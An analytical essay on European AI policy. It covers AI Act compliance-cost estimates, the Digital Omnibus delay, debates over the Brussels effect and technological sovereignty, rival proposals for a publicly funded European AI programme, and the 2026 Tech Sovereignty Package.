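In March 2026, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, repeated the EUR 31 billion figure in the headline of an article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article gives no source for the figure, but it is probably Mueller's, because the article also repeats his claims of 40% of profits and a 20% fall in investment. If so, it was a forecast for 2021–25, when the high-risk duties did not apply.

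In the article, Bonefeld-Dahl estimates the cost at EUR 3.3 billion a year. This matches the study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, but she attributes her figure to a DIGITALEUROPE briefing, so the match may be a coincidence. She also gives a range of EUR 320,000–600,000 for the initial costs of a firm with 50 workers. The lower figure fits the 2021 study. The upper one comes from the German AI Association and seems to wrongly include EUR 300,000 of yearly operating costs.

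### Overlapping laws and shared responsibility

Some of the legal fees that the 2021 study left out come from conflicts between laws. Companies told the researchers that they would need lawyers to reconcile the AI Act's duty to keep records and datasets with the GDPR's duty to keep as little personal data as possible. In a 2022 CEPS paper, *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis*, Renda and three co-authors looked for overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies between the Act and other EU digital laws. The European Parliament later published a long study on the same subject, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, which includes a "thinking exercise" on what ideal digital legislation would look like.

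The cost study also simplified by treating the developer of a system and the company using it as one. Renda and colleagues thought that if a manufacturer bought an AI system, retrained it on its own data and built it into a product, an examiner would probably have to audit both companies' data, but it was unclear how. Engler and Renda took up this problem in their 2022 paper, arguing that the proposal assumed one company would put each system on the market and be responsible for it. They described seven ways companies might share the work. General-purpose AI makes the problem harder, because the developer of a model may not know that a customer is using it for something high-risk.

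Renda has also written for the OECD about reliability engineering as a way of managing AI risk. Reliability engineers work out how a system could fail, how often and with what consequences, then add safeguards and keep monitoring the system in use. This approach suits AI because an AI system can become less accurate after approval as conditions change. The approach is harder to apply to discrimination because engineers need a definition of failure, and people disagree about which unequal results are unfair.

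### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, delayed them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal set the latest start dates at December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws.

The European Commission explained that national authorities and the bodies that assess products were not ready, and that technical standards were missing. It warned that these delays could significantly increase the cost of compliance. Renda and colleagues had listed both problems in 2021, reporting that qualified examiners were "in extremely short supply" and that no widely accepted standards for AI existed. They expected these problems to make costs higher in the first years.

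Bonefeld-Dahl argued for a delay and for moving machinery, medical devices and radio equipment to a more flexible part of the Act. One of her examples was a manufacturer that developed an AI camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night. The firm abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. The cost study estimates what firms would spend on compliance, not the value of projects they would give up.

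Because of the delay, nobody can yet compare the 2021 estimates with what firms spend under the high-risk rules. The comparison will be difficult even when the duties apply, because some firms have been preparing since the Act was adopted, and work they did because of the law may look like business as usual. Many companies also now adapt a general-purpose model instead of commissioning a custom system for EUR 170,000.

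The 10% assumption should be easier to check. The Act requires providers to register most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database, which will give researchers a count. They will still need an estimate of the total number of AI systems.

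## European technological sovereignty

The AI Act sets conditions for selling AI in Europe but can't oblige anyone to sell it there. Renda argues that Europe also needs technological sovereignty, the ability to develop, run or choose key technologies without depending on a few foreign suppliers.

In *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2024) wanted Europe to work with foreign researchers and to use private companies' resources under set conditions, so he does not equate sovereignty with self-sufficiency. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, similarly define sovereignty as the ability to make "meaningful choices" about technology. By that test, a country that can switch between several foreign suppliers is more sovereign than one stuck with a single supplier, even if both import everything.

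### The Brussels effect

Sovereignty also differs from regulatory influence, which Europe already has. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Global companies may follow EU rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs more, and foreign governments may copy EU laws. Apple, for example, gave up its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger.

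In March 2022 Renda wrote the brief *Leveraging digital regulation for Strategic Autonomy* for FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats. He concluded that the Brussels effect is real, but that public debate exaggerates it and that it may gradually erode. Renda thought the EU could not keep its leading role through regulation alone. It would also have to build coalitions with other countries and develop a "self-standing, semi-open technology stack".

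A technology stack is the set of layers a digital service needs, from chips and data centres to cloud software, AI models and applications. "Self-standing" suggests Europe could keep the stack running without foreign help. "Semi-open" probably means outsiders could supply parts of it or use it on terms Europe sets, which would fit the conditions in his 2024 paper. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) proposes a similar stack that Europe would lead and share with other countries, ideally including the United States.

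Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, disagreed that the Brussels effect was eroding in *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023). He argued that a market's influence depends on how much it imports, not how fast it grows, and the EU takes about 30% of the world's imported services. Meta earned 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%, although Apple's figure also covers India, the Middle East and Africa. A manufacturer that dislikes EU rules can sell its goods elsewhere, but a digital company that already operates everywhere would lose its European revenue if it left.

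Events since then support Renda's view of governments more than his view of companies. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels effect losing steam*, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea have retreated from competition rules that resembled the EU's. Zuleeg (2025), in *The Death of the Brussels Effect*, thought political change in the United States was ending an effect that Europe's economic decline had already weakened. Meyers (2025), in *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*, accepted that companies were increasingly withholding new services from Europeans but thought the main causes of the effect were still in place.

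Meyers's argument also creates a difficulty for Renda. If the Brussels effect depends on Europe importing a lot and keeping its markets open, a European stack that replaced imports would weaken it. Coalitions could make up for some of this loss. In *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, Kamath and Teevan propose that the EU write open standards with India, Brazil and Japan, so that these would not depend on the EU's market alone. Renda, however, expects investment to increase Europe's influence. In the podcast *Europe's AI moment* (Future is Blue, 2025), he warned that the AI Act might have limited influence abroad without more investment and innovation at home.

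### The case for public investment

Renda set out most of his case for investment with the economist Pierre-Alexandre Balland. In *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind* (2023), they expected AI to redistribute power globally and change almost everything about how people live and work. Who controls AI is important if it will affect companies, public services and elections that much.

They thought Europe had already been harmed by missing the first wave of AI. Platforms such as Facebook and Amazon attracted users with free or cheap services, collected their data and used it to train recommender systems, which choose what each person sees. Better recommendations kept people online for longer and produced more data. iWiW, a Hungarian social network, started almost two years before Facebook and reached 4 million users, but shut down after Facebook entered the market. Europeans therefore spent two decades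 seeing content that foreign companies had selected, and the same companies now had the data, customers and computers to lead in language models.

In this account, Europe's dependence is a problem because foreign companies build their own values into AI and foreign powers can use that dependence to put pressure on Europe. The argument about values is the weaker one. Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) points out that a European company could also build a biased model, and that the rules a company follows matter more than where it comes from.

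Regulation can't guarantee Europe access to AI models made elsewhere. On 12 June 2026 the US government sharply restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which many European companies had begun to rely on (Bradford, *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, 2026). According to Meyers's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026), officials feared that attackers would use the models to break into computer systems. No EU law could have kept the models available. This is much better evidence for Renda's argument than anything he had in 2023 or 2024.

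Renda also argued that private investors would not close the gap with the United States. The table gives his figures, with a newer estimate of patent shares from CEPS's *That's a Wrap on Ideas Lab 2026* (2026), a conference summary:

| Measure | US | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2023 (EUR billion) | 62.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of funding for leading AI start-ups, 2023 | 61% | 17% | 6% | – |
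| Share of AI patent applications, seven years to 2023 | 34% | 22% | 11% | – |
| Share of AI patents, 2026 summary | 30% | 27% | 10% | – |

The two patent estimates may use different methods, but both put the EU far behind. The start-up figures cover 822 companies and exclude any that had been sold or listed on a stock exchange. The 2023 paper gives 6% as the share of the EU alone, while the 2024 paper says the figure includes the UK. The 2023 description is probably right, since it appears with the original data.

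Low investment doesn't by itself show that the EU should pay for AI models. Meyers blamed Europe's lack of large technology companies on a shortage of risk capital and an incomplete single market, and fixing those problems might cost the public less than funding models. The market has also produced European models, such as those of the French company Mistral. Renda objected that Mistral's EUR 600 million funding round in 2024 came largely from North American companies, alongside French banks. The foreign funding matters if sovereignty requires European owners, but less if it only requires a supplier that foreign governments can't easily cut off.

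Balland and Renda thought national efforts were too small and separate. Four regions, around London, Paris, Eindhoven and Munich, produced more than a quarter of Europe's AI patent applications, but inventors mostly worked with others in their own country. The Paris region had stronger links with Rhône-Alpes than with London. Balland and Renda wanted an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that several European countries built together.

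The patent data shows that European AI hubs are poorly connected, but without a comparison with American hubs, it is hard to tell how much this explains Europe's position. London, Europe's largest AI hub, is outside the EU, so an EU programme can cooperate with it but can't direct it.

### Rival plans and a combined design

In his 2024 paper, Renda compared six proposals for a large European project:

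| Proposal | Goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mission IT | Coordinate industrial policy across the whole technology stack | None given |
| AI moonshot | Build European alternatives to the leading generative AI | EUR 100 billion, 2024–29 |
| CERN for AI in science | Give scientists computing power, training and transparent public models | None given |
| European language model | Develop an open model in three sizes | EUR 10 billion |
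| Sovereign technology fund | Pay for open digital infrastructure, such as digital identity and payments | EUR 10 billion |
| Generative AI mission | Make Europe globally competitive in generative AI | None given |

Renda proposed Mission IT in 2019. He had considered a mission devoted to AI but decided that AI development had no single, easily specified set of milestones, so he chose a broader mission that would also cover data, cloud services, skills, and social and environmental effects.

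Two research associations, CLAIRE and euRobotics, proposed the moonshot in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They wanted a central hub for a network of AI centres across Europe. The Commission's scientific advisers proposed the CERN for AI in science, which would also spread its work over several sites but would serve scientists in every field. Robert Praas, who assisted Renda with the 2024 paper, proposed the language model in CEPS's *Launching an 'AI moonshot' to develop a European large language model* (2024). Its smallest version would run on a phone, and its largest would be comparable to GPT-4.

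Renda thought the proposals were compatible and combined them into one programme, which aimed to develop advanced, trustworthy AI and get science, industry and public services to use it by 2035. The programme would fund several lines of research at once, because nobody knew which would work. One candidate was neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules of reasoning. He thought American researchers had neglected reasoning and that Europe could use its strength in that area to make AI more reliable. That was a risky bet even in 2024, and within months American companies released models trained specifically to reason.

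Renda wanted to separate the programme's governance from its leadership. Researchers, companies and other groups would have representatives in the governance, while a few entrepreneurial leaders would have wide discretion over the work. Research and testing would take place across Europe. Some parts would have to wait for others. For example, public services would need secure digital infrastructure before they could use the new AI. Preparatory research could start in 2025, but most of the work would fall under the next long-term EU budget and end in 2034.

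The price would be EUR 100–120 billion over seven years, or about EUR 14–17 billion a year. Renda gives no breakdown. The upper figure equals the sum of the three budgets in the table, but this may be a coincidence.

Renda acknowledged that the paper is a draft for discussion. He listed questions the EU should answer before spending the money, including what would happen without the programme and whether another approach would work better. Impact assessments of proposed laws cover the same questions, but the paper does not answer them.

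### Would the money be better spent elsewhere?

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe has more to gain from using AI than from building it. Developers can copy one another's advances, so a lead at the frontier doesn't last. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly trained its successful 2025 model partly on output from OpenAI's models. Europe could adapt existing models to its industries and help companies use them to become more productive.

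Calcara (2026), in a policy brief for a Brussels university centre, reports that the share of European firms using AI rose from 7–8% in 2021 to about 20% in 2025. Many use it mainly for marketing, sales and administration, and few have moved from trials to using it throughout their business.

Renda's design covers both building and adopting AI, and in 2023 he and Balland wanted to connect AI hubs with established industries. But a limited budget forces a choice between building and adopting. The better reply to Bruegel is that adoption increases dependence, because the more European firms build their work around a foreign model, the more they lose if a foreign government cuts them off.

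Bruegel partly accepts this, since it would fund enough computing capacity to keep the economy running during a disruption. The remaining disagreement is about how good Europe's fallback needs to be. An open model somewhat behind the best could keep hospitals and offices working, but it might not be enough for cybersecurity, where attackers may have access to the strongest models. The American restrictions also suggest that even a temporary lead at the frontier can matter greatly.

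Calcara objects to Europe copying the whole stack, since even the United States imports many of the components for its data centres. The scarcest are high-bandwidth memory chips, which come mainly from South Korea. Calcara wants Europe to secure supplies through partnerships with South Korea and Japan, and to pool its orders so that it becomes an important customer. Europe would then concentrate on applications in fields such as healthcare, where it has good data.

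This is a strong argument against any plan to make everything in Europe, but a weaker one against a semi-open stack, which could include Korean memory. Renda's 2024 paper calls for breakthroughs in chips, connectivity, robotics and other hardware without ranking them, so it gives little help in deciding what Europe should make and what it should buy.

In *Europe's Twin Dependencies*, Küsters and Wolf (2026) counted European alternatives in 61 categories of digital services and scored how hard it would be for customers to leave each category's main suppliers. AI and computing categories averaged 4.1 European alternatives, compared with 8.1 elsewhere. Twelve categories combined a high risk of lock-in with six or fewer alternatives, seven of them in AI and computing. The count doesn't measure quality, and their AI group includes web browsers and spelling tools. It still gives a better idea of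 where to start reducing dependence than the general estimate that Europe gets 80% of its digital technology from abroad.

In *Why an artificial intelligence moonshot for Europe is a bad idea*, the economist Wim Naudé rejects the idea of a publicly funded AI project. He argues that Europeans can drink excellent coffee without growing it, and that the EU can set standards for imported AI as it does for food. The comparison works for quality but not for security of supply, because many countries grow coffee and very few companies make the best AI.

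Naudé also argues that the moonshot's EUR 100 billion is about 10% of the EU budget, more than double the 4.4% of the US budget that went to the Apollo programme. This comparison is misleading because the EU budget is about 1% of the EU's economy, whereas US federal spending in the 1960s was nearly a fifth of the American economy. The moonshot would cost roughly 0.1% of the EU's economic output a year, while Apollo at its peak cost about 0.8% of US output.

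His other criticisms are harder to answer. Nobody can say exactly when Europe will have "trustworthy" AI, whereas Apollo's success was obvious to everyone. Renda had seen this problem in 2019. In 2024 he wanted measurable objectives with deadlines, but "cutting-edge trustworthy AI solutions" is not one. A more precise goal would soon become outdated because AI changes so quickly. For example, a programme that aimed to match GPT-4 would have been out of date long before 2034.

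Naudé suspects the research associations of seeking public money for themselves. Renda's design doesn't remove that risk, since existing associations would take part in its governance and could help steer funds towards their own members. Giving independent leaders control of the budget would reduce the risk, as long as they could stop failing projects.

Renda had defended the cost in his 2024 paper, before Naudé's article came out. He wrote that the EU should compare the price with the likely benefits and with the cost of doing nothing. He added that national governments and foundations could pay part of it, and that the United States and China planned to spend more. His figure for the United States, USD 32 billion a year, was a proposal by a group of senators, not an approved budget. Higher spending elsewhere also doesn't show that Europe would spend its money well.

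CEPS (2025) made a similar argument for EuroStack, a plan for a full set of European digital infrastructure, calling its cost a "tiny fraction" of the cost of doing nothing. Renda is one of the contributing experts to *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025). The cost of doing nothing could be very large, but it justifies a particular programme only if that programme would prevent much of it.

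### From AI factories to the Tech Sovereignty Package

In July 2024, the month Renda's paper was published, von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources as CERN does, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*. Researchers had been calling for a CERN for AI since 2017, so the timing is weak evidence of Renda's influence. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France announced EUR 109 billion of AI investment and the Commission announced EUR 200 billion, according to the Centre's *Europe's tech compass is starting to point north*. Both totals relied heavily on private money.

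The Commission also set up "AI factories", which give companies, especially small ones, access to supercomputers. Renda considers them necessary but thinks many are in the wrong places. In *We cannot build Europe's digital future on national preferences*, an article by the Danish IT industry association IT-Branchen, he argues that Europe should build on countries' real capabilities. The factories' locations don't match the leading AI hubs or the places with the most specialists, and they don't necessarily have competitive energy prices.

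These criteria can conflict, because a city with many specialists may have expensive electricity. Companies can use a supercomputer remotely, so cheap power may matter more for the machines, while being close to a hub may matter more for the staff who help companies use them. Choosing sites by capability would also tend to favour rich regions, though Balland and Renda found that Estonia and the Bucharest and Budapest regions specialised in AI more than their size would suggest. Governments that expect nothing for their own country may be less willing to pay.

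CEPS helped found the European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty in November 2025, with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and institutes in France and Poland. The network plans to map Europe's dependencies, which Renda's 2024 paper did not do, and to develop ways to measure progress. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty (ETRS)*, Renda says that Europe needs this analysis to strengthen its sovereignty and security "without sacrificing competitiveness".

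The Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American restrictions. Digital Watch's *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* (2026) describes two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. These measures look more like EuroStack than a CERN for AI, since they deal mainly with infrastructure and software.

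Blancato (2026) writes in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* that the Commission weakened a requirement for public bodies to buy European technology, to avoid more tension with the United States. Parliament and Council could still strengthen it. A strict requirement would give European suppliers reliable customers, which Renda (2024) credits with helping American technology companies in the Apollo years, but it could also leave public services with worse or more expensive products. In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, Küsters, Eckhardt and Kullas call the package the Commission's most coherent attempt so far to reduce dependence, but warn that reducing dependence by shutting out competitors would only postpone Europe's problems.
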